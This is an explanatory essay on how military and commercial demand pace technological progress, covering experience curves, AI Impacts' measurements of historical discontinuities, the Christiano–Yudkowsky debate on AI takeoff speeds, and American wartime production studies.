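# How commercial and military demand set the pace of new technologies

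## How two kinds of buyer push a technology forward

Radar, jet engines, computers, satellites and drones have all had two kinds of customer: armed forces that wanted an advantage over an opponent, and firms and households that wanted to save money, earn it, or do something nothing else allowed. Economists and strategists have argued for decades about how much technical progress each kind of customer pays for, and whether the two together make progress hard to stop. Another question is whether a technology that improves in small steps, each with a buyer, can still suddenly change what people can do.

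### The vocabulary

A dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress and used it in the 1990s for technologies that were behind weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful uses. People who work on arms control and export control still use it in this sense. Elsewhere, it can now cover anything with a good intended purpose and a harmful use that its developers did not intend, even if the military is not involved. A surgical robot deliberately used to harm a patient is dual-use only in this broader sense. Righetti and Boulanin adopt the broad sense because they are studying misuse. The narrow sense is more useful for asking who pays for a technology, because it identifies two customers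 with separate budgets.

An emerging technology is still improving fast, and its main uses are not yet settled. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, give five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence (the field holds together over time), prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. They add that the impact is uncertain because most of it lies in the future. An older definition by Cozzens and colleagues, reproduced in *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022), includes untapped market potential. This attribute is the closest to demand, because it means that people would pay for something nobody has sold them yet.

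Governments can pay for technology by funding research or by buying finished goods (procurement). Research grants pay for an attempt, which leaves a laboratory with knowledge and perhaps a prototype. A factory with a procurement contract has orders to fill, so it has a reason to learn how to make the same product in large numbers.

Spin-off is the passage of a technology from military to civilian use. The usual example is ARPANET, a computer network that the Pentagon's research agency funded and that grew into the internet. Spin-on is the reverse. Righetti and Boulanin give the example of ROS, an open software system that its developers intended for civilian robots and that now has a military version, ROS-M. Dual-use pressure is the combined push from commercial buyers and military programmes that each pay for improvements.

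### The cycle and its arithmetic

A hypothetical maker of infrared cameras spends 100,000 dollars building its first unit. An army that has no other way to see in the dark orders 200 and pays more than that for each. The maker spends part of the profit on a sharper sensor, which gives the army a reason to order again. Meanwhile, the production workers get faster, scrap fewer parts and find cheaper suppliers, so each camera costs less to make. As the price falls, fire brigades start buying, followed at a much lower price by carmakers. Their orders pay for further improvements and bring the cost down again, until people who had never thought of owning a camera like this can afford one. Revenue pays for better performance while repeated production lowers the cost, and a technology can have a lot of either with little of the other.

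The fall in cost tends to follow a regularity, the experience curve. Its other name is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer who described it in aircraft manufacture in 1936. Unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. As a formula:

C(n) = C(1)·n^(−b)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, then after ten doublings the 1,024th costs 100 × 0.8^10, or about 10.7. At the same rate, the invented camera would cost about 18,000 dollars at the 200th unit, 5,200 at the 10,000th and 1,200 at the millionth.

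Each doubling of total production takes twice as many extra units as the one before, so the first takes one and the tenth takes 512. Suppose a single customer buys 100 units every year. Total production reaches 100 after one year, 200 after two, 400 after four and 800 after eight, so each 20% saving takes twice as long as the one before. For cost to fall at a steady rate per year, total production has to grow exponentially. If it doubles every two years, for example, cost falls by about 10.6% a year. One customer with a fixed budget can't sustain that growth, but new kinds of customer can, at least for a while, which is why their arrival matters so much to the cycle.

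The curve's percentage describes past products, differs between them, and may not hold in the future. The curve also doesn't prove that experience lowers costs. Lower prices attract buyers, so falling costs would accompany rising production even if factories learned nothing from practice. American war orders in the early 1940s are a useful check on this, because the military did not order bombers in response to falling prices.

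### High prices and high volumes

Armed forces judge equipment against what an opponent has. A radio that still works after a winter in a ditch may be worth many times the price of one that mostly works, because a failure can lose a position or a crew. So they pay a great deal for performance and reliability, and they buy in small numbers. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, describes the usual twentieth-century arrangement as closed innovation, in which the military sets the requirements, secrecy and patents keep outsiders away, and weapons are improved in small steps from existing ones. Costs tend to climb over time. Her examples are the F-22 fighter, the Arleigh Burke destroyer and the Trident II missile, which the services kept upgrading to meet new standards, reduce risk and protect the money already spent.

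This fits poorly with the simple version of the cycle. The experience curve describes how unit cost falls as a factory makes more of a product that stays much the same. Each time a buyer orders a few dozen units and then changes the specification, production starts on a new curve, where units are expensive again. Military spending of this kind can improve performance a great deal without ever producing a cheap version.

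Firms and consumers buy differently from militaries. They weigh a product against its price and whatever they already use, and they seldom pay 100,000 dollars for a bad first version. They also tolerate occasional failures, and there are many more of them. Cronin calls the corresponding pattern open innovation, in which companies design for low cost and ease of use to reach the largest possible market, and people who don't know how the product works buy it, alter it and find new uses for it.

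The two kinds of buyer therefore work best in sequence, with one who cares little about price at the start and others who care a lot about it afterwards. Even then, each stage has to pay for the next. According to a book note on the website Fourmilab, progress in microchips depended both on engineers solving each problem and on the market for each generation being large enough to fund the next. If the cheapest version anyone can make still costs more than the next group of customers will pay, the cycle stops.

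Writers disagree about how much technology passes between the two markets. Cronin argues that publicly funded research from the 1960s to the 1980s drove the technology boom of the 1990s, and that all the major components of the smartphone derive from US government programmes. Jürgen Scheffran of Hamburg University is more sceptical. Writing in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* by Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), he grants that people have often seen the military as a pacemaker of technology but says they exaggerated the spin-offs. He adds that civilian products are poorly suited to military tasks, and military products to civilian ones. His claim about exaggeration deserves some caution, because he gives no figures and the volume is a plea to keep military work out of civilian research institutions. The mismatch is easier to believe, because the two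 buyers ask for different things.

Scheffran also identifies a drawback of spin-on. An army that uses mass-market technology saves the cost of developing it. But if the technology is sold on the world market, the army's opponents can buy it too, and they benefit from the same low prices that high-volume production brings.

Cronin dates the American shift toward commercial buyers to 1993, when the government deliberately opened maturing information technologies to commercial development around the world, and research money and tax incentives moved from defence to civilian industry. She argues that progress only seemed to speed up afterward, because technologies were combining in new ways and spreading to more people. She offers no measure of pace, and her claim may be wrong for particular technologies. It is still a useful warning, because wider access to a technology is easy to mistake for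 faster improvement in it.

### From steady demand to a sudden change

Out of this cycle comes an argument about where it leads. It runs as follows:

1. Each small improvement pays whoever makes it.
2. If one firm or state declines to make it, a rival will.
3. So the technology keeps advancing in small steps.
4. Small steps in performance do not guarantee small steps in effect.
5. So steady progress can still end in a jump, an advance far ahead of the earlier trend, in what people can do.

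The argument concludes only that a jump can happen, which a single good example would establish, and leaves open how often jumps occur. These premises alone don't justify expecting a jump in any particular technology.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that commercial and military demand would push nanotechnology forward, by which he meant building things atom by atom. The goal was the assembler, a molecular machine that could bond atoms into almost any stable pattern and so make almost anything, including more assemblers. Reaching it would take many steps, he wrote, but "each step will bring the next in reach, and each will bring immediate rewards". Eli Lilly was already selling human insulin made by bacteria, and chemical firms would want enzymes that did dirty processes more cleanly. Aerospace companies would buy diamond fibre by the ton, which he gave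 as one small reason why military competition would drive the field forward, as it had driven others. He thought the race would continue whether anyone wished it or not, barring worldwide destruction or worldwide controls. He expected these modest, profitable steps to lead, within ten to fifty years, to a breakthrough as profound as the industrial revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons combined.

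Forty of those years have passed, and nobody has built a general assembler. The forecast runs until 2036, so it has not strictly failed, but its claim about immediate rewards looks doubtful. The Fourmilab note recalls a time when lack of funding seemed to be the main thing keeping nanotechnology from taking off as semiconductors had. A technology can earn money at its first stage and a lot more at its last, yet have a long middle stage that no customer wants to pay for. A race can end in worldwide destruction or worldwide controls, but it can also end because the customers leave, as they did with supersonic airliners.

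In later writing quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler observed that competitors typically reach a technology threshold, the level at which some new use becomes possible, years apart. He cited nuclear weapons, satellites, computer chips and stealth aircraft. He also thought that nanotechnology might unfold at the speed of digital media, and he worried that this could cause sudden military imbalances. Hanson compares such sudden change to a helicopter carrying hikers from one valley to another far away. If Drexler is right about the gaps, the claim that a rival will take the step may be true in the long run but offer no reassurance in the years before the rival does.

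Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, discussed Drexler's book in *Wired* magazine. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, a series of "small, individually sensible advances" adds up to great power and great danger. Joy emphasized a change of customer. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons came from largely military technologies developed in government laboratories. Corporations were doing almost all the development of the new technologies, for plainly commercial uses and under the competitive pressures of global capitalism. Joy thought this change affected who could use the technologies as well as how fast they advanced. An atomic bomb had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the newer technologies might let small groups cause comparable destruction with knowledge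 alone.

This contrast is oversimplified. Cronin finds an earlier open period in the late nineteenth century, when tinkerers developed radio, the aeroplane and high explosives, all of which mattered in later wars. Joy's own career included both military and commercial work. Before Sun, he worked for the Pentagon's research agency, putting the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system on the internet. His forecast relied directly on the cycle. He wrote that electronics with single molecules as circuit elements would become enormously lucrative within the decade, and that the profits would draw investment into every other kind of nanotechnology. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. By 2020 neither the industry nor the assembler had appeared.

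Drexler and Joy both use self-replication to support the claim that matters most, that small steps need not have small effects. An assembler can build more assemblers, and Joy wrote that one robot can become many, while a bomb goes off only once. If a machine can copy itself, it is easy to see how a small step could have a large effect. But missiles, microchips and airliners do not copy themselves, so the claim needs a different justification for technologies like these.

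According to Cronin, Germany entered the Second World War with more advanced technology than Britain but failed to use radar effectively. Britain built radar into every part of its air defence, which more than made up for its technical disadvantage in the Battle of Britain. What radar achieved depended heavily on how people organised its use, as well as on the quality of the sets.

Joy also reports an objection from his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer. When Joy asked him about a future in which people merge with robots, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy did not dispute that the steps would be small, but he doubted that anyone taking them one at a time would notice where they led.

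## Why small steps can still end in a jump

Steady progress can end in a sudden change in several ways, even without self-replication. Almost any new record looks impressive at first, so recognising such a change requires a standard of comparison. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about the future of artificial intelligence, compares each record with the trend before it. It measures the size of a jump as the number of extra years the old trend would have needed to reach the same level.

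### Measuring a jump in years

Take a measure that has grown 2% a year for as long as anyone has kept records. A new machine arrives and scores four times what the trend predicted for that year. Since 1.02^70 is almost exactly 4, the old trend would have taken another 70 years to get there, and the machine is 70 years ahead. In general:

J = ln(R) / ln(1 + g)

J is the size of the jump in years, R is the new value divided by the expected value, and g is the yearly growth rate before the jump.

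A jump is easier to calculate when progress adds a fixed amount each year. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a trend that rises by two units a year. The last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and a new one reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers note any jump of more than ten years and call it large if it exceeds a hundred. They don't count it as a jump when a technology stands still for a century and then catches up all at once, because it has only returned to its trend.

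J depends as much on the old growth rate as on the new achievement. A fourfold gain is a jump of 278 years on a trend growing 0.5% a year, but less than eight years on one growing 20%. A hundred-year jump takes a sevenfold gain at 2% a year, and a gain of about 400 trillion times at 40% a year, which is close to doubling every two years. A technology already improving quickly because many buyers want it will therefore almost never show a large jump on this measure, even if it changes people's lives every few years.

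The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the old trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship by the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) uses Royal Navy warships to represent ships in general, and estimates that the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing by a steady percentage. But the warships had been growing faster and faster, and against a curve that accelerates in the same way, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

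### What AI Impacts found

The AI Impacts team collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. It offered readers a bounty for suggestions and found others by searching for images of graphs with abrupt bends. The researchers then looked for historical data and finished work on 37 or 38 trends (Grace gives both numbers). At each new data point, they estimated the trend so far and calculated how far ahead of it the point was. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend had been clear enough to make the departure from it meaningful. Ten jumps were both large and robust.

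| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 100 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
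| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

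Three of the ten items on the list are weapons, and the aeroplane of 1919 was a modified bomber. Strong demand doesn't explain the whole list, though. The *Great Eastern* was centuries ahead in size, but the Far Eastern trade, for which Brunel designed it, never had enough traffic to fill its holds. It ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay cables, including that of 1866.

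Because a single event can move several measures at once, AI Impacts (2015) counts 14 large robust jumps across 12 of its 38 trends. These jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points in an average trend but, according to Grace, about 14% of total progress.

A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it brought a jump. The team found that penicillin caused no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, and that Eli Whitney's cotton gin brought only a moderate and doubtful jump in cotton processing. The best chess programs improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that they never got ten years ahead of their trend.

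The kind of measure mattered much more. Grace uses "product feature" for a property that is good to have but isn't the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship or a gun's rate of fire. The 16 trends that measured product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including small and doubtful ones, against 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job, and they had two jumps in total, neither large.

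Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the pace of progress. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. If the link is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. Some of it may be arithmetic, since a new technology that improves faster than the old one can produce both a jump and a steeper slope when it starts setting the records.

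### How far to trust the counts

The researchers acknowledge that they looked for technologies that had jumped. About 32% of their trends contain a large robust jump, which they offer only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The 14% figure and the contrast between product features and other measures come from the same skewed collection. The counts also depend on how the team divided its subject into trends. Four trends measure the height of the tallest structure or building in slightly different ways, and three measure the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The Atlantic trends account for four of the ten large events. Grace adds that much of the data is unreliable and that "robust" was her own judgement, although she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

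*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, tries to get around the selection problem by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, since the list's editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. The author judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had big jumps. If a third of those twelve passed AI Impacts' stricter test, about 8% of technologies would have a large robust jump somewhere in their history, which is a quarter of AI Impacts' own figure.

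One would expect a less selective list to give a lower figure, but this figure rests on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles and a guess about the one third. Another problem, raised by a commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study, is that the list mixes broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms, and a broad field has many more chances to contain a jump. The two studies had eight technologies in common, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of them.

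Large jumps are uncommon, but nobody has a good estimate of how uncommon. Individual cases are more useful for showing how small steps can produce a jump.

### The Atlantic crossing of 1919

Passenger liners got gradually faster for about eighty years, and the fastest held a title called the Blue Riband. Then in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the record liner.

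The jump in crossing speed came from an increase in aeroplanes' range, not a sudden increase in how fast they flew. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. Grace points out that if it could have held that speed across the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and a nonstop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Crossing in stages was slow. The first crewed aircraft to do it, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown, took more than ten days.

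For sixteen years aeroplanes gained both speed and range, but the extra speed did not count towards the Atlantic record because no aeroplane could fly that far. When their range passed the threshold of 1,600 miles, all the speed they had gained counted at once. The jump was big because aeroplanes had been improving faster than ships and had taken so long to reach the threshold.

The size of the jump is less certain than the table suggests. If a fourfold gain was worth 351 years of progress, crossing speeds had been rising by only about 0.4% a year. But the record for liners had recently risen faster, from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 in 1909, or 1.3% a year. On that trend, the flight was some 95 years ahead. The jump is striking on either trend, but it counts as large by AI Impacts' definition only on the longer one.

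Someone paid for every stage of the progress towards a transatlantic flight. The war had created a market for bombers, which needed to carry heavy loads over long distances, and a cash prize from the *Daily Mail* newspaper encouraged pilots to try the crossing. Nobody had to buy an aeroplane because it could nearly cross the Atlantic. Steady, paid progress on range and speed could therefore produce a sudden change in whether an aeroplane could make the crossing. The intercontinental missile later developed in much the same way.

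People could also have seen the jump coming well in advance by tracking how far aeroplanes could fly, since that distance was approaching the width of the Atlantic. A graph of Atlantic crossing speeds would have included only ships until the first aeroplane made the crossing.

### A new use with richer customers

Crossing a threshold lets a technology enter a contest that people already care about. Daniel Levinthal, a scholar of business strategy, was more interested in technologies that move into a use their makers had not planned for. In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998), he compared this move to the way new species form. When a few birds end up on an island, their genes are at first the same as those of the birds they left behind. But their environment is different, and over many generations it can turn them into a new species.

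Levinthal argued that technologies develop in a similar way. When a technology moves to a new market, the equipment hardly changes at first. The new customers then want different things from it, which changes the direction of development, and they may have much more money, which changes the pace. If the resulting version is good enough, it can return to the original market and displace the technology already used there.

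His main example was wireless. In the late 1880s the German physicist Heinrich Hertz built a spark transmitter and a simple receiver to test whether the electromagnetic waves predicted by James Clerk Maxwell's theory existed. His apparatus only had to produce waves he could detect and measure in a laboratory. More range would have been of little use to him, and there was no market for it.

In the 1890s Guglielmo Marconi used similar equipment to send telegraph messages. His customers included navies and shipping companies, which had no other way to reach a vessel beyond the horizon. They wanted longer range, so he worked on stronger transmitters, larger aerials and more sensitive receivers. In 1901 he reported receiving a signal from across the Atlantic.

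Speech was harder to transmit than dots and dashes because it needs a continuous wave, and a spark gives only short bursts. Engineers developed machines that could generate a continuous wave, and later the vacuum tube, which could also amplify a weak signal. Telephone companies wanted amplifiers for their long-distance lines, and armies bought tubes in quantity during the First World War. By 1920 most of the technology needed for broadcasting already existed, but it was made for people who wanted to talk to one other person. The American manufacturer Westinghouse started a regular station in Pittsburgh that November, partly to sell receivers. Households turned out to want enormous numbers of receivers that were cheap and easy to use.

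Ron Adner and Levinthal used the same history in *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies* (2002) to argue that the dramatic part of technological change often lies in how a technology is applied, while the technology itself develops gradually. AI Impacts' results fit this. Wireless suddenly gained new users and uses, but the team found no jump of more than ten years' progress in its measures of telecommunications performance, and thought it unlikely that radio had produced one in the speed of messages.

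Spin-off and spin-on are both changes of application, so a technology with military and civilian customers has more than one route to this kind of sudden change. The theory explains such changes afterwards much better than it predicts them. Historians write about the moves that worked, and there is no comparable record of devices that people tried in a new market and then abandoned. A graph of past progress would not have helped much either. The range of Marconi's radio signals grew year after year, but nothing in that trend pointed to families listening to music at home.

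### New physics and hidden work

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, had to be cooled below 4.2 kelvin, about four degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years researchers slowly found warmer ones, mostly metals and alloys. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductors much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers who had switched to oxides found a ceramic that worked at around 30 kelvin. A related one worked above 90 the following year, and by 1988 the record was about 125.

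The old research had been making small gains in a family of materials that was close to its limit, and more funding would have brought more small gains. A new physical principle, or a new kind of material, starts a different trend with a different ceiling. The record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. The atomic bomb, which came soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, is the extreme case. But new science seldom has this effect. Grace looked at a list with about 70 comparably important discoveries from the twentieth century and thought that few had led directly to a new capability.

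Secrecy can produce a jump even when the work proceeds at a steady pace. Suppose a public technology improves by 2% a year, while a hidden laboratory starts from the same point and improves its own version by 20% a year. After eight years, the laboratory's version is 4.3 times as good as when it started, a level the public technology would need about 66 more years to reach. People outside the laboratory see the whole gain at once when the technology is revealed, although those inside saw it build up year by year.

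A commenter on the LessWrong essay thought this outside view was the one that mattered. The commenter argued that a historian with enough archives and hindsight can make nearly anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution, and suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for the other groups who had to make decisions about them. As an example, the commenter asked whether European ships, which improved gradually for their builders, had also done so for the Aztecs.

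This complaint about the yearly measure is fair, but it applies differently to commercial and military buyers. A firm has to show customers what it is selling, so a finished commercial product rarely stays hidden for long, while an army can keep a weapon secret until the day it is used. Where military money pays for most of the work, rivals may know little about the steps that led to the weapon.

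### Why competition ought to smooth things out

Each of these routes to a jump leaves something valuable unused for years, such as speed that can't yet cross an ocean or equipment that nobody has thought to sell to households. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubts that this happens much when people are competing for the money. In *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 blog post about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive, he argued that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If the thing would be worth a fortune, he reasoned, the slightly worse version would be worth nearly as much, so somebody will build that first. The same is true of each version before it, so by the time the really valuable one appears, earlier versions have already provided most of the gain.

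*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example of a small step causing a jump. A company makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. On the day its chief executive creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions. From the outside this looks like a sudden leap in ability, but it can only happen if the company has ignored an obvious way to make money for years, and rivals would normally have used it first. On this view, demand from both commercial and military buyers makes jumps less likely, because it gives more people a reason to look for what others have missed.

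Christiano thinks jumps are possible. According to the essay, he put the chance of a fast transition to advanced AI at about one in three. His argument covers only measures that somebody is paying to improve, and he accepted that a property nobody is trying to improve can change very quickly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, replied that progress can be smooth on the right graph and still be sudden in its effects. The essay gives a made-up example in which an AI's IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, at the same rate, society changes completely. Yudkowsky also pointed out that regulation can keep the slightly worse version of a technology off the market, and that some inventions, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, had no earlier version that was nearly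 as useful.

Both men then gave examples, and history has enough inventions to illustrate either position. The essay compares the exchange to a game of tennis.

The Atlantic telegraph is a good test, because many people plainly wanted faster messages. Before 1858 even the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message across. The businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a cable in nine years and put a lot of his own money into them. Christiano's argument depends on there being a slightly worse version that is worth slightly less, but a cable that stops a hundred miles short of the shore is worth nothing as a telegraph. So there was no series of steadily better crossings, and the jump of 2,085 years was in message speed, which people were willing to pay for.

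The first cable was still slow, and it failed after about a month. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Later progress looks much more like what Christiano would expect, since AI Impacts found that the total capacity of cables under the Atlantic grew fairly smoothly. Competition seems to have worked well once companies had a product they could improve a little at a time.

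The Paris Gun is more direct evidence for his view. This German First World War gun fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was around one mile. It was a bad weapon in most respects, with a small payload, a barrel that wore out quickly and only enough accuracy to hit a city. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time, but that nobody thought it worth building until the Germans wanted to frighten Parisians. If she is right, the jump in altitude came from a sudden change in demand.

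Large jumps may therefore occur mainly in measures that nobody was paying for, and in a few products that are worthless until they are complete. AI Impacts' counts offer some support for this. Eleven of its 16 product features had at least one large jump, and none of the six measures of main performance did. But six is a small number, and the team chose its trends partly because it could find data on them. A ship's size is much easier to look up than its value to its owners, and Grace warns that the team may have missed jumps in measures like value. She lists as an open question whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into improving them. Answering it would require comparing what buyers spent on each measure with how that measure progressed.

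## American war production and research, 1940 to 1945

In May 1940, after the fall of France, President Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 military aeroplanes. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States lacked the capacity to build them. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) reports that American factories built twice that number in 1944 alone.

During the war, the US government placed most of the orders, and it cared more about getting weapons quickly than cheaply. This makes the war the best available test of whether military demand causes faster progress or only accompanies it. Peacetime sales figures can't show which is true.

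### Why peacetime figures are not enough

Using the experience curve to argue for government orders assumes that growth in total production, or experience, makes costs fall. But lower prices also attract buyers and so increase production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) leaves this problem aside.

Products also get cheaper for reasons that have nothing to do with how many of them anyone has made. A camera maker benefits from better glass even in a year when it sells no cameras. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a simple model by the economist William Nordhaus to explain how misleading the combination can be. In the model, unit cost is:

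c = c₀·Z^(−b)·e^(−at)

Z is experience, b sets how much the factory learns from it, and a is the yearly rate at which the cost would fall anyway. Sales grow at a yearly rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and each 1% fall in price adds another ε% to them. If all this continues steadily, an economist who plots cost against experience will measure a slope of:

β = −(a + bd) / (aε + d)

A factory that learns nothing from experience, so that b is zero, can still show a plausible experience curve. Suppose its costs fall by 5% a year anyway, its sales grow by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to price, and each 1% off the price adds 2% to sales. Then β is −0.05/0.15, or −1/3, and cost appears to fall by about 21% every time experience doubles, close to Wright's figure of about 20% for aircraft.

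Adding a time trend to the calculation, to absorb any improvement that happens regardless of production, seldom works in practice. Production of a successful product tends to grow by a similar percentage every year, so experience rises steadily with time and researchers can't separate their effects. Similarly, if every child has had one lesson a week since turning five, researchers can't tell whether children read better because of their lessons or because of their age.

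To separate the two, researchers need a customer who pays little attention to price and whose orders rise steeply and then fall.

### Orders set by the battlefield

American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Officials first used twelve criteria to place contracts, including price. By March 1942 the War Production Board was using only three: fast delivery, keeping the best factories for the products that were hardest to make, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A government review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

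Manufacturers had little reason to save money either. Many contracts repaid a firm's costs and added a fixed fee, and the government could renegotiate almost any large contract afterwards to limit the profit to what it thought fair. A firm that cut its costs might win more orders, but it couldn't keep much of the saving. Costs still fell. Renegotiation also gave firms a reason to keep detailed accounts, which are useful to historians.

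Orders also rose and then fell. Ford started making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. By the following spring output had dropped sharply, and it never fully recovered. The labour needed for each car fell more or less continuously throughout the run, by about half in total. If a high rate of output had made the M-20 cheap to build, it should have become more expensive when output dropped.

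Data on a single vehicle can't show whether experience or the passage of time made production more efficient, since both continued to increase after September 1943. Lafond and colleagues therefore combined data on many products whose orders rose and fell at different times. They collected 152 monthly series on the labour used to build aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 previously unpublished series from Ford's archives. For another 523 military products, they took an early and a late unit cost from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. They also used price indices for the branches of the War Department.

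| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Fall for each doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| War Department contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Both experience and time mattered in all three sets of data. If the researchers ignored time, the labour figures gave a saving of 20% per doubling, the same as Wright's. Their preferred calculation, which allows for time, gives 14%. Across the three sets, they attribute roughly half of the fall in cost to experience and half to the time trend. They still call the proportions roughly similar in the version published two years later, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022).

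"Half" is a loose summary of shares that range from a third to three fifths. The labour figures come mostly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast, and they leave out materials and machinery. The contract prices are the weakest evidence because the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers gave each branch its own time trend, although the margin of error was wide. They also left the Quartermaster Corps out of the combined estimate because its prices had risen. The Corps bought ordinary goods such as clothing. Factories had been making these in bulk for years, so they had less left to learn.

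Some products became much cheaper as factories made more of them, but others hardly did, so a government that wants to make a technology cheaper by increasing production should first check that its cost responds to production. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures for research on each product, so "experience" in their results includes the effects of anything that grew along with production. For example, a firm that was selling thousands of engines may also have been spending more on improving them.

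The time trend covers progress that didn't depend on making more of one particular product, but some of that progress might not have happened in peacetime. Military research grew very fast during these years, and some of its results must have reached factories whatever they were making. The half of the saving credited to experience may therefore understate the war's total contribution.

### Inside the aircraft plants

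Ilzetzki objects that, although the government may have chosen between bombers and fighters for military reasons, it gave the bomber orders to the plants it expected to deliver. In his records, the production lines that had built the most aircraft by May 1945 were already more productive sixteen months earlier. A curve fitted to such data therefore partly reflects good factories winning contracts. The criticism applies to most of the labour figures in the table, since 124 of the 152 series describe aircraft. It applies less to the other two sets, which don't compare one plant with another. Those sets also show smaller experience effects.

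Ilzetzki's solution was to predict each production line's orders from the national output of the same broad type of aircraft, leaving out the line itself. This gave him a measure of demand that the line's own performance could not have caused. In 1943, for example, the air force wanted many more fighters because it had found that bombers needed escorts. In one raid that August, on a German town beyond the fighters' range, it lost 60 of 376 bombers. The resulting surge in orders reached every fighter plant, including the inefficient ones.

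On this measure, every extra 1% of demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, rose by a similar amount. The gains were largest in plants that had already been running their buildings and machines for the most hours. After the same increase in orders, their output per hour rose 60% more than in other plants, and their total factor productivity rose about twice as much. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity, because a plant with no idle machines to switch on has to find a better way to work when new orders arrive.

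The better method was often one that other industries already used. Before the war, aircraft firms built each plane to the customer's specification, and a Ford executive who visited a San Diego plant compared the work to tailoring a suit. Carmakers had used production lines for decades, but aircraft managers thought planes were too complicated for them, and peacetime orders were too small and erratic to justify the expense. Large wartime orders justified it, and the firms hired managers from the car industry to help. Mass production was in this sense a spin-on, a civilian technique that the military paid to adapt. The busiest plants also outsourced about 10% of their production hours within six months of a rise in demand, and they controlled absenteeism better than other plants.

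This part of the argument is weaker than the part about demand because the busy plants were not chosen at random. The busiest plants tended to be older, for instance. Ilzetzki found slightly larger differences after controlling for age, but controls cannot account for everything that distinguishes one plant from another.

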